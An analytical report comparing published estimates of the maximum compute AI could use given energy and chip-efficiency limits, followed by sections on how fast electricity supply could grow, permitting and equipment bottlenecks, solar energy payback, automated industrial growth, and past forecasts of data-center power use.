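GATE gives a range of 8e34 to 5e41 FLOP a year, or 2.5e27 to 1.6e34 FLOP/s. The low end combines the world's present energy use, 5e20 joules a year, with a CMOS efficiency two standard deviations below the central estimate. This low end is about double what those inputs should give, because GATE treats primary energy as electricity.

GATE's upper figure combines an efficiency two standard deviations above the central estimate with 100% of the Earth's energy budget. Nobody could use that much energy on a habitable planet. If it came from fusion, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 67°C of warming. Solar panels couldn't collect that much either. Panels that are 20% efficient and cover all land would power the same chips at 5e32 FLOP/s, a thirtieth of the upper figure.

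Ho and colleagues published a total of around 1e35 FLOP a year. They also start from 5e20 joules, but multiply it by their median CMOS ceiling for 16-bit arithmetic, 2.9e14 FLOP/J, and round the product down from 1.5e35. Their total converts to about 3e27 FLOP/s, almost the same as GATE's low end. GATE's pessimistic case is therefore an ordinary one for anybody who expects AI to keep using 16-bit numbers. At that precision, GATE's central cap would fall to about 4e29 FLOP/s.

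Ho and colleagues add that training runs above 1e35 FLOP would likely need a radical change such as adiabatic computing. That holds if a run is limited to a year of today's energy supply. With GATE's energy supply, which is a hundred times larger, conventional chips could perform about 1e37 FLOP a year at 16 bits.

The gap between present AI compute and the cap depends on which estimate of present compute is used. GATE begins its simulations in 2025 with 1e28 FLOP a year for running AI systems. This figure comes from two estimates of the capacity of the world's AI hardware, 1e29 and 3e29 FLOP a year, reduced about tenfold because AI can't use all of that capacity. The cap is 20 billion times GATE's figure, but about 450 million times the 1.4e22 FLOP/s that AI data centers could have performed in 2025, based on their electricity use.

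### Sharma's totals and one brain-equivalent per person

Sharma multiplies each power budget by 1e12 FLOP/J and divides by 1e16 FLOP/s per brain. He gets 2e9 brain-equivalents if all the world's present energy went to computing, 1e12 for a Type I civilization and 3.8e22 for Type II. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, each total is ten times higher. The world's present energy could deliver only about 7.3 TW of electricity, which lowers the first total to 7e8 at 1e16 FLOP/s per brain.

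He also asks what share of the world's energy would provide one brain-equivalent for each of 10 billion people, which takes 1e26 FLOP/s in total. A Type I civilization could do this with 1% of its energy, even with 2026 chips. For the Earth's present energy supply, he considers three efficiencies that hardware might reach by 2035: 1e13, 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/J. The table also includes today's efficiency and the shares of delivered electricity. A share above 100% means the supply is too small.

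| Efficiency (FLOP/J) | Share of all energy, Sharma's method | Share of delivered electricity, brain at 1e16 | Share of delivered electricity, brain at 1e15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e12 (2026) | 500% | 1,400% | 140% |
| 1e13 | 50% | 140% | 14% |
| 1e14 | 5% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 1e15 | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.14% |

If a brain takes 1e16 FLOP/s, counting conversion losses rules out the 1e13 case, because the world couldn't supply one brain-equivalent per person even if it used energy for nothing else. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, 14% of the electricity would be enough.

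The lowest of the three efficiencies is also the most plausible for 2035. GPU efficiency at a fixed precision has been doubling about every 2.7 years, or growing tenfold every nine years. At that pace, chips would reach 1e14 FLOP/J around 2044 and 1e15 around 2053, and 1e15 is above Ho and colleagues' median ceiling for 16-bit CMOS. Sharma is inconsistent about the efficiency needed to continue the current trend in training compute. He uses 1e13 FLOP/J when he calculates shares per person, but elsewhere says the trend would need about 1e14. Using the higher figure cuts the required share of energy from 50% to 5%.

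Sharma concludes that physical capacity doesn't limit machine cognition. This holds relative to the energy AI uses now, which is well under 1% of the world's total. But he also writes that the world's present energy, if all of it went to computing, would provide more compute than a Type I civilization gets from 1% of its energy, while his table shows it would provide a fifth as much. With 2026 chips and his figure for the brain, energy does limit how many people could each have a brain-equivalent.

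### Forethought's estimate of room for growth

Instead of a total, Forethought estimates how many times AI's power use could grow:

1. Data centers use 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10% to 20% of that, so AI uses 0.1% to 0.3%.
2. AI's share could grow 100-fold, to between 10% and 30%.
3. Solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy capture 3,000-fold.
4. Together these allow a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude.
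5. Capturing the Sun's whole output would add another factor of a billion, or nine orders of magnitude.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) uses the same five and nine orders of magnitude to estimate how far AI progress could go.

The starting share is now out of date. By 2025, AI-focused data centers used about 0.5% of the world's electricity, so a hundredfold increase would take AI to about half of it. *What an Earth aligned economy now requires from AI hyperscalers* (Exponential Roadmap Initiative, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the electricity use of AI servers to grow about 30% a year through 2030. If AI data centers follow that rate, they will use about 200 TWh in 2026, or 0.6% of the total. Growing from that share to 10% to 30% would be only a 16- to 50-fold increase.

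This correction makes little difference to the result. Multiplying 16 to 50 by 3,000 gives 48,000 to 150,000, which is still about five orders of magnitude. Forethought had already rounded 5.5 orders of magnitude down to five, which offsets most of the correction.

A bigger problem is that the calculation multiplies a share of electricity by an increase in total energy. If only electricity grows 3,000-fold, it reaches 1.1e16 watts, and AI gets 1.1e15 to 3.3e15 watts. If all energy use grows that much, AI gets about five times more, but the total is twice the sunlight that reaches land, so the electricity reading is more plausible. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2020) separately estimates that highly efficient solar panels over most of the planet, including the oceans, could supply more than a thousand times present energy use. That is about 1.9e16 watts, or 5,000 times present electricity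 generation, which is enough for Forethought's 3,000-fold increase in electricity but not in total energy.

Under the electricity reading, however, the space estimate is too low. Multiplying AI's original power use by 300,000 and then by a billion gives 1e24 to 3e24 watts, less than 1% of the Sun's output. If AI kept its share of 10% to 30%, it would get at least 3.8e25 watts. The preceding step ends at 1.1e16 watts, and the Sun emits 35 billion times that, so space would add about ten and a half orders of magnitude instead of nine, or ten if collectors convert a third of the light. The factor of a billion is close to the ratio between the Sun's output and the sunlight the Earth intercepts, about 2 billion.

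The five orders of magnitude on Earth also depend on covering an enormous area with solar panels. Panels on a tenth of the world's land would generate about 5.4e14 watts, and 10% to 30% of that is 2,300 to 7,000 times what AI data centers will use in 2026 at the IEA's growth rate. If people would accept covering at most a tenth of the land, the figure falls to 3.4 to 3.8 orders of magnitude.

### The totals side by side

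Forethought lists better chips and more chips as separate sources of growth. A reader commenting on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* noted that this split doesn't affect the overall hardware limit, which is operations per joule multiplied by the maximum number of joules. The reader also pointed out that the cost of chips limits AI now more than energy does, so cheaper manufacturing could add a few orders of magnitude to chip technology's contribution. Cheaper manufacturing would help people approach the energy bound sooner, but it wouldn't raise the bound.

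Forethought estimates that present chips achieve 1e13 FLOP/J, that the current technology could improve 200-fold, and that the Landauer limit is 3e19 FLOP/J. The table multiplies these efficiencies by 1.1e15 to 3.3e15 watts, which is Forethought's power estimate interpreted as electricity.

| Estimate | Power (W) | FLOP/J | FLOP/s | Brain-equivalents at 1e15 | Brain-equivalents at 1e16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
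| Sharma, all present energy | 2.0e13 | 1e12 | 2.0e25 | 2.0e10 | 2.0e9 |
| GATE, low end | 1.6e13 | 1.6e14 | 2.5e27 | 2.5e12 | 2.5e11 |
| Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 1.6e13 | 2.9e14 | 3e27 | 3e12 | 3e11 |
| Sharma, Type I | 1.0e16 | 1e12 | 1.0e28 | 1.0e13 | 1.0e12 |
| Forethought, improved present technology | 1.1e15–3.3e15 | 2e15 | 2e30–7e30 | 2e15–7e15 | 2e14–7e14 |
| GATE, central | 1.6e15 | 4e15 | 6.3e30 | 6.3e15 | 6.3e14 |
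| GATE, high end | 1.6e17 | 1e17 | 1.6e34 | 1.6e19 | 1.6e18 |
| Forethought, Landauer limit | 1.1e15–3.3e15 | 3e19 | 3e34–1e35 | 3e19–1e20 | 3e18–1e19 |
| Sharma, Type II | 3.8e26 | 1e12 | 3.8e38 | 3.8e23 | 3.8e22 |

GATE's central total is about 300,000 times Sharma's total for present energy. GATE's power budget is 80 times larger and its chips are 4,000 times more efficient, so the assumed chips account for most of the gap. Both estimates are reasonable, but Sharma calculates what present hardware could do with more power, while GATE calculates what the best conventional hardware could do.

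The close match between GATE and Forethought's first row is weaker evidence than it looks. Both take their estimate of how much chips can improve from Ho and colleagues, so an error in it would affect them equally. Their power budgets agree mostly by coincidence, since GATE caps energy at 1% of the Earth's heat or sunlight, while Forethought multiplies a very large solar supply by a guessed share.

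Reflective Disequilibrium estimates that solar power over most of the Earth could run quadrillions of human brains, or of AI computers that use as much energy as a brain. It gives no figure in FLOP. Dividing 1.9e16 watts by 20 watts per brain gives about 1e15 brains, at the bottom of that range. To run on 20 watts, as a brain does, AI hardware would have to perform 5e13 FLOP/J if matching a brain takes 1e15 FLOP/s, or 5e14 FLOP/J if it takes 1e16. These efficiencies are 50 and 500 times Sharma's figure, and both are below the 4-bit CMOS ceiling.

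### Power tiers and three levels of efficiency

The next table separates the choice of energy supply from the choice of hardware. It gives the FLOP/s available if all the power in each row goes to AI. Dividing by 1e15 or 1e16 gives brain-equivalents.

| Power tier | Watts | 2026 data center (1e12 FLOP/J) | 4-bit CMOS ceiling (5e15) | Landauer limit (3e19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centers, 2025 | 5.5e10 | 5.5e22 | 2.8e26 | 1.7e30 |
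| World electricity, 2025 | 3.6e12 | 3.6e24 | 1.8e28 | 1.1e32 |
| All present energy, as electricity | 7.3e12 | 7.3e24 | 3.7e28 | 2.2e32 |
| Solar panels on a tenth of the land | 5.4e14 | 5.4e26 | 2.7e30 | 1.6e34 |
| Waste heat at 1% of sunlight | 1.6e15 | 1.6e27 | 8.0e30 | 4.8e34 |
| Solar panels on all land | 5.4e15 | 5.4e27 | 2.7e31 | 1.6e35 |
| Type I | 1.0e16 | 1.0e28 | 5.0e31 | 3.0e35 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8e26 | 3.8e38 | 1.9e42 | 1.1e46 |

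Chips at the CMOS ceiling could do more computation with the world's current electricity generation than a Type I civilization could do with 2026 chips. With hardware at that ceiling, the data centers of 2025 could run 280 billion brain-equivalents of 1e15 FLOP/s each. Perfecting CMOS would therefore increase total compute on Earth more than covering every continent with solar panels.

The comparison somewhat understates present hardware relative to the other two columns, because the 2026 column allows for memory, networks and cooling, while the others count only arithmetic. The CMOS and Landauer columns also use lower precision, with 4-bit and 8-bit operations respectively. With 16-bit operations, the CMOS figures would be about sixteen times lower, and perfecting chips would increase compute less than covering all land with solar panels.

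### Which input changes the answer most

The formula multiplies and divides its inputs, so a tenfold change in any input changes the number of brain-equivalents by a factor of ten. An input's influence therefore depends only on how many orders of magnitude its plausible range spans.

| Input | Range | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Power, including the whole Sun | 7.3e12–3.8e26 W | 13.7 |
| Efficiency, up to the Landauer limit | 1e12–3e19 FLOP/J | 7.5 |
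| Efficiency, up to the CMOS ceiling | 1e12–4.7e15 FLOP/J | 3.7 |
| Power, on Earth only | 7.3e12–1e16 W | 3.1 |
| Compute share (Sharma's range) | 0.1%–50% | 2.7 |
| Computation per brain | 1e15–1e16 FLOP/s | 1.0 |
| PUE | 1.1–1.5 | 0.1 |

Power affects the bound most if people might one day collect the Sun's whole output. For a civilization confined to the Earth, efficiency has the largest effect, though only by a small margin if chips remain CMOS. PUE has almost no effect. Using 1e15 or 1e16 for a brain also makes little difference to a long-run bound, and it shifts every row by the same factor, so it can't change which scenario supports more AI.

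Some of these ranges reflect choices about how much power to capture more than errors in the estimates. The Sun is known to emit 3.8e26 watts, for example, but it is uncertain whether anyone will build the collectors. It makes more sense to pick a power tier first and then estimate the error within it.

Simply adding up the errors exaggerates the result, because independent errors seldom all go in the same direction. If they are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, they combine as

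total error = √(a² + b² + …)

where a and b are the errors in orders of magnitude. GATE's range shows the difference. Its efficiency varies by 1.4 orders of magnitude in each direction, which is two standard deviations, and its energy supply varies by 2. GATE pairs the lowest efficiency with the lowest energy and the highest with the highest, so the errors add to 3.4. That is a factor of 2,500 either way, which is exactly how 2e38 becomes 8e34 or 5e41.

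GATE gives no probabilities for its energy figures. If its extremes for energy are also two standard deviations from the center, the combined error is √(1.4² + 2²) = 2.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 275. The range then narrows to 2e28–2e33 FLOP/s. The chance of both inputs falling below their low values would be about 1 in 2,000.

Adding another order of magnitude of uncertainty for the brain raises the combined error only from 2.4 to 2.6 orders of magnitude. Sharma puts the joint error in his brain-equivalents at 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude, from the brain figure and AI's share of computing. But his ranges for these, one order of magnitude either way for the brain and 0.4 either way for AI's share (5% to 30%), combine to only about 1.1. AI's share of present computing also doesn't affect his totals for Type I and II, because he assigns all their computing power to AI.

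The square-root rule fails when errors are correlated. More efficient chips make AI cheaper to run, so they could also increase the share of energy that AI companies can afford. Both inputs would then tend to be high or low together, and the total error would be closer to the sum of the two errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between two errors the size of GATE's, the combined error would be 3.0 orders of magnitude instead of 2.4.

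Better research would help most on energy, GATE's largest source of error. Halving the energy error would reduce the combined error from 2.4 to 1.7 orders of magnitude, while halving the efficiency error would reduce it only to 2.1. Part of the first reduction is possible now by excluding the top of GATE's energy range, because using that much energy would make the Earth uninhabitable.

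## How fast energy supply could be expanded

The power plants added worldwide in 2025 can generate about 180 GW on average, or 5% of present electricity output. At 5% growth a year, electricity output would take about a century to reach what solar panels on a tenth of Earth's land could supply. Some researchers think factories run by robots could reach that level in about a decade. The energy needed to make solar panels would not prevent growth that fast, but waits for permits, grid connections and scarce equipment now delay many projects by years.

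### New power plants in 2025 and 2026

| | Total added (GW) | Solar | Wind | Batteries | Coal, gas and other | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | 53 | 27 | 6 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| United States, 2026 (planned) | 86 | 43 | 12 | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| China, 2025 | 543 | 315 | 119 | not counted | 109 | 120 |
| World, 2025 | 808 | 511 | 159 | not counted | 138 | 180 |

The American totals come from EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), and most of the breakdown from Enerdata. China's total comes from The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The last category for China includes about 93 GW of coal and gas plants, 75% more than it added in 2024, according to The Sun Daily's *China's renewable energy boom sets new record in 2025* (2026). The world total follows from International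 Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures, reported by TaiyangNews, that renewables added 692 GW and made up 85.6% of all new capacity.

The last column is much smaller than the first because most new plants are solar farms, and batteries only store electricity. China's figure shows the conversion:

1. Wind and solar supplied 22% of China's electricity in 2025, according to China's State Council (2026), or about 260 GW on average.
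2. Their capacity averaged about 1.62 TW over the year, so they ran at 16% of it.
3. The same calculation gives 46% for all other plants.
4. The new plants can therefore average 434 × 0.16 + 109 × 0.46, or about 120 GW.

For the world, the table uses a capacity factor of 15% for solar, which follows from Ember's output figure and the capacity in IRENA's *Renewable energy highlights 2026* (2026). The assumed values for wind and the rest are 25% and 46%. For the United States, the table uses 22% for solar and a third for wind because American sites are sunnier and windier.

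World electricity demand rose by about 90 GW in 2025, half of what the new plants can supply, so some older plants ran less. Supply could grow faster without more construction if the older plants kept running as much as before.

The generating capacity China added in 2025 would produce about twelve times as much electricity on average as the capacity the United States added. Yet almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026). US developers added a record 58 GW in 2002, 57 GW of it gas-fired, according to EIA (2025). The additions planned for 2026 would beat that record in capacity, but probably not in the electricity they could generate.

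### Permits and grid connections

Developers need land and permission before they can build. One American power line required approval from 1,700 landowners, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). Even a solar site with no grid connection takes one to two years to acquire and permit. The Carnegie Endowment finds that American AI projects still move faster than those in most other countries, but permitting rules are tightening and political opposition is growing.

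The next wait is for a grid connection, because the grid operator first has to study how a new power plant or data center would change the flow of power and whether the lines can take it. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and later 55 months, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data centers in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, faced waits of up to seven years in 2025.

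China has expanded its grid along with its power plants. S&P Global reports that the country opened four ultra-high-voltage lines in 2025, bringing the total to 46, and can now move 370 GW between provinces.

### Transformers, turbines and reactors

Connecting a large site to the grid usually requires new power lines and transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site. Epoch AI notes that this can take years, which is one reason developers look for power that needs no new connection.

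Gas plants have been the usual alternative, but the turbines are scarce. CSIS found that the main manufacturers had orders extending past 2028, so a plant whose turbines were ordered in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. Building the plant itself can take as little as a year.

Epoch AI reports that turbine manufacturers plan to increase production. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028, while Siemens plans 22 GW a year through 2027 and over 30 GW by 2028. Together they would make almost 250 GW from 2026 to 2030. American customers provide about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If turbine sales follow the same split, about 70 GW would go to the United States for all uses, including AI.

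Nuclear power takes even longer to expand. The last two large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. Restarting closed reactors is quicker, but few are in good enough condition. Microsoft has a deal to buy power from one of them, an 835-megawatt unit at Three Mile Island, starting in 2028. CSIS expects new small reactor designs to contribute significantly only by the mid-2030s.

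| Source of power | Typical wait in the United States |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data center in Northern Virginia | up to 7 years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | 4.6 years (median) |
| Large combined-cycle gas plant | 3–4 years, or more with a turbine backlog |
| Small simple-cycle gas plant | 1.5–2 years |
| Solar off the grid, with batteries and some gas | 2–4 years |
| New large reactor | about 10 years |

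### Paying more to get power sooner

Simple-cycle gas plants are faster to build because they leave out the steam turbine that larger plants use to recover waste heat. They burn more fuel for the same electricity, and in some of Epoch AI's examples they cost over 50% more to build. To get power even sooner for its Memphis data center, Elon Musk's xAI rented gas generators that fit on trucks, at a much higher cost per unit of electricity than a large plant, and ran turbines before it had permits for them.

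Such premiums are small beside the cost of waiting. Paying double for a gigawatt of power over five years would cost an extra $3 billion. At OpenAI's 2025 revenue per gigawatt, a year's delay would forgo more than three times as much. (Revenue isn't profit, but a company that already owns the chips has paid most of its costs.)

Off-grid solar panels avoid both the connection queue and the turbine backlog. A proposal described by Epoch AI would power data centers of 100 MW to 1 GW with solar panels, batteries and some gas. It estimates that the American Southwest has room for over 1,000 GW of these data centers. The proposal gives a building time of about two years, but the steps it lists add up to two to four years.

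Running a 1 GW data center day and night on solar power takes about 4.5 GW of panels, because panels average about 22% of their capacity. They would cover about 135 square kilometres, more than twice the area of Manhattan. The site also needs enough batteries to last the night. The United States had over 40 GW of grid batteries after 2025, and a few companies are trying used car batteries as a cheaper source. As of its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt data center powered mainly by solar.

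### Is power the bottleneck for American AI?

CSIS calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing, and reports that large cloud companies can't power all the chips they already own. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than chips, according to Rui Ma's *AI's bottleneck is power*. In 2025 Anthropic projected that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and warned that the energy system wasn't ready. AI companies want faster permits, so they have an interest in this argument, but idle chips would be direct evidence for it. Fortune (2025) reports that Ma, who runs a media company covering Chinese technology, found that AI developers in China treat energy as a "solved problem".

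Epoch AI thinks people overrate how much power supply will limit AI. American electricity supply stayed flat for decades, but so did inflation-adjusted prices, which suggests that customers didn't want much more. Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 GW by 2030 and estimates how much different sources might provide. Gas turbines could supply a large part of it, and solar farms built at the 2024 rate could supply about 40 GW. Spare capacity could provide another 76 to 126 GW to users with flexible demand. Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay data centers by months rather than years, partly because companies that can afford the chips could pay triple for electricity.

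The total would be hard to secure for AI because the 40 GW of solar would require almost every new solar farm to serve AI, and factories and utilities also want the turbines. At the rate planned for 2026, five years of new American plants would supply about 85 GW on average, which is less than AI would need. However, construction could speed up. CSIS notes that developers built over 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005.

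That leaves flexible use. CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity in the United States, while Epoch AI finds plenty, but both can be right because they count different hours. CSIS counts only the capacity that grid operators can rely on at peak demand, which is 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 78% of a gas plant's and 13% of a solar farm's. By that measure, American capacity hasn't grown since 2010, despite 172 GW of additions. Epoch AI counts the capacity that is spare in the other hours of the year. Using it depends on whether data centers will cut back at the peaks. Google has agreed to do so in Indiana and Tennessee. But technology companies objected when PJM proposed making this compulsory if too few volunteered, and Epoch AI accepts that nobody has tried it on anything like this scale.

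Events since then mostly favour Epoch AI. Its tracking shows that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, with no slowdown as of September 2026. But its argument depends on willingness to pay, and the Texas pause shows that a state can refuse connections regardless of price. The evidence best fits the intermediate position in Works in Progress, that the United States has enough energy but can't connect power plants and data centers to the grid fast enough.

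China's lead in electricity supply also doesn't directly give it a lead in AI. Ma thinks China's bottleneck is turning electricity into computation, because its own chips are less efficient, and Epoch AI adds that it has too few of them.

### The energy needed to make solar panels

Even if money and permits were no obstacle, the energy needed to make solar panels would limit how fast solar power could grow. A panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to generate the energy used to make it. For large solar farms with today's silicon panels, this is about a year, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on automated industry.

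Suppose people used all the electricity from a group of panels to make more panels. After a year they would have had enough energy for a second group of the same size, so the stock would have doubled. If each new panel started work at once, its output would also go into making panels, and growth would compound during the year:

stock after t years = starting stock × e^(t/T)

Here T is the payback time in years and e is about 2.72. With a payback of one year, the stock would grow 2.7-fold a year and double every eight months. Binder also calculates a payback of 1.57 years for a solar-powered electricity industry, using American data on what industries buy from one another. With that figure, the stock would grow 1.9-fold a year and double every 13 months. At that rate, the world's solar panels, whose output averaged 317 GW in 2025, would take about 12 years to reach the output of panels on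 a tenth of the land.

Solar capacity grew 27% in 2025, far below this limit. Making that year's panels took energy equal to only about 2% of the world's electricity, so something other than energy is limiting solar growth.

The calculation leaves out several things that would slow growth:

- **Other uses of energy.** The maximum rate leaves no electricity for AI or anything else. If half the output went to other uses, the doubling time would rise from 13 months to 26.
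- **Delays.** If each panel started work six months after the factory used the energy, a one-year payback would allow doubling every 12 months instead of eight.
- **Supporting equipment.** The one-year figure excludes batteries, long-distance power lines and the factories that make the panels.

Better technology could raise the limit a great deal. Binder sketches a solar power system with very thin panels that last one year instead of 25, so they need far less material. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. With factories and construction delays also included, capacity could double every 16 days. The design relies on abundant robot labour and on perovskite cells, a type of thin solar cell that nobody yet makes at this scale. Binder cautions against taking the precise numbers too seriously.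 On these estimates, energy wouldn't prevent very fast growth, but robots and chips have longer supply chains and might take much longer to multiply.

### Robots that build power plants

Binder's estimate for present technology starts from government tables that record what about 400 American industries buy from one another and how much equipment each owns. In the first essay in the series, Binder assumes that computers and $30,000 robots replace all workers, then calculates how fast the economy could grow if it put all its output into more factories, machines and power plants.

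| Assumptions, with factories staffed around the clock | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers replace workers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Same, with electricity from nuclear plants | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Same, with electricity from solar panels and batteries | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel, and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Same, with people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

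Power supply would start more slowly, because electricity is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two years to double again. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, almost four times the rate that 2025's new plants would allow.

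Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which Binder cites as a similar result, also arrives at a doubling time of about a year for fully automated industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* describes three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robot factories copy themselves, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. In it, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling. Such speeds are physically possible, since the fastest algae double in a couple of hours, but Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

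The tables are good evidence that existing kinds of machinery could reproduce themselves in a year or two, because they record actual purchases by factories. They are weaker evidence about construction time. In Binder's model, a two-year delay before new buildings start work lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. He thinks robots could finish a factory in three to six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days. But robots alone wouldn't shorten a seven-year wait for a grid connection. Governments would also have to change the rules, or the factories would have to generate their own power.

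### Mining and materials

Fast growth would use up the best ores. One reader of Binder's series calculated that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, with smaller increases for iron and other ores. But mining is only about 1% of output, so these increases lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a more serious problem, because building enough equipment for a fourfold larger economy would use most of what remains.

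Binder also lists the materials his thin solar power system would need. The table converts these requirements into the average power at which known reserves would run out.

| Material | Needed for 1,000 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at (TW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | 60 |
| Iodine | 91 | 6.3 | 70 |
| Tin | 12 | 6.0 | 480 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 540 |
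| Copper | 884 | 980 | 1,100 |

Panels on a tenth of the land would supply about 540 TW. Builders could extract iodine from seawater and probably design cells without cesium. By Binder's figures, all known copper resources, including deposits too expensive to mine today, would be enough for 1,700 TW, less than a third of what he expects from covering all land. This contradicts his claim that copper would run short only after panels covered most of the land. Aluminium could replace copper in many of the wires, which would reduce the amount of copper needed.

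The speed of mining is a stronger objection than the amount of ore. The world mines about 23 million tonnes of copper a year, so supplying the copper for 540 TW would take all of present output for about 20 years. Robots would have to open new mines as quickly as they built factories, and a new copper mine now often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production.

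## When AI electricity demand would reach supply limits

If data centers' electricity use kept growing 15% a year, close to its recent pace, it would match the world's current electricity generation around 2055, or around 2041 at 30% a year. The date depends much more on how long fast growth lasts than on how much energy is available. Similar warnings go back to at least 2015, and most of the older forecasts have turned out too high.

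### How growth turns a limit into a date

Dividing a limit by present use gives the number of times that use can grow. A logarithm converts this into years:

years to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present use) ÷ ln(1 + g)

Here g is the yearly growth rate and ln is the natural logarithm. For slow growth, ln(1 + g) is close to g, so many authors divide by g instead. World electricity generation is 66 times what data centers used in 2025, and ln 66 is 4.19. At 15% growth, ln(1.15) is 0.14, so data centers' use would reach current world generation in 30 years.

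Raising a supply limit a thousandfold delays the date demand reaches it by 49 years at 15% annual growth and 26 years at 30%, whatever the original limit. Errors in the starting estimate of demand also matter little. The Energy Institute's figure for data centers in 2025 is 62% above the IEA's, but using it brings every date at 15% growth forward by only three and a half years. The growth rate matters far more, since halving it roughly doubles the time to reach a limit.

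If supply also grows, its ln(1 + g) is subtracted from the denominator. If electricity generation grew 5% a year, about the rate that the power plants built in 2025 would allow, data centers growing at 15% would take 46 years instead of 30 to use all the electricity generated.

Even after power use stops growing, AI compute could rise 29% a year until chips reach their efficiency ceiling, assuming GPUs keep improving at their recent pace.

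### Forecasts from 2015 to 2021

Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, forecast that data centers would use 3% to 13% of the world's electricity in 2030, up from 1% in 2010. They worked for the telecoms company Huawei, and they estimated electricity use from data traffic. Their middle scenario goes like this:

1. Traffic through data centers grows from 1,400 exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in 2010 to 107,000 in 2030.
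2. Each exabyte takes 0.14 TWh in 2010, which makes 196 TWh in all.
3. Electricity per exabyte falls 10% a year until 2021 and 5% a year after that, ending at about 0.028 TWh.
4. Data centers therefore use almost 3,000 TWh in 2030.

The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030* gives the exact figure as 2,967 TWh, or 7.5% of the world's electricity. In the best scenario, efficiency improves 15% a year until 2021 and consumption is about 1,100 TWh. In the worst, efficiency improves 5% a year throughout and consumption is about 7,900 TWh. Including networks, televisions, phones and the manufacture of all this equipment, the range for 2030 was 8% to 51% of world electricity. Andrae and Edler doubted the worst case because they thought the cost would prevent it, and they expected a result between the best and middle scenarios.

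Actual electricity use was soon below that range. *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (Masanet et al., 2020) used data on installed equipment and how it was run to estimate that data centers used about 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, according to Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). The middle scenario implies about 480 TWh for 2018 if traffic grew steadily. Both studies have nearly the same figure for 2010, so the forecast must have been wrong about traffic or efficiency. If the traffic forecast was right, electricity use per exabyte fell about 19% a year, faster than in the best scenario.

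Masanet and colleagues are probably the better guide to that decade. A review of 258 estimates from 46 publications found credible global models from only two research groups, including theirs. Mytton, who co-authored the review, describes it in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*.

Andrae also forecast, in Climate Home News' *‘Tsunami of data’ could consume one fifth of global electricity by 2025*, that information and communication technology could use 1,200 or even 3,000 TWh by 2025, and up to 20% of all electricity. These figures are inconsistent, since 3,000 TWh is about 9% of the electricity the world used in 2025. Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. Mytton puts networks at 260 to 360 TWh in 2022, so the two together come to roughly 800 TWh, excluding people's own devices. Andrae has since lowered his predictions, but the old ones still circulate out of context, according to Data Center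 Dynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies*.

The American chip industry's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (Semiconductor Research Corporation, 2020) compared computing's rising energy demand with the world's energy production. In *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, Zhirnov (2021) forecast that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world was expected to produce, and he called for chips a million times more efficient.

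Zhirnov puts computing's energy use in 2018 at about 1e18 joules, or 280 TWh. The world's energy supply was about 600 times larger, so computing's energy use would have to grow 34% a year for 22 years to reach it. At that pace, computing would have used about 2,100 TWh in 2025, more than four times what data centers actually used. The total should also include computers outside data centers, but they would hardly make up the difference.

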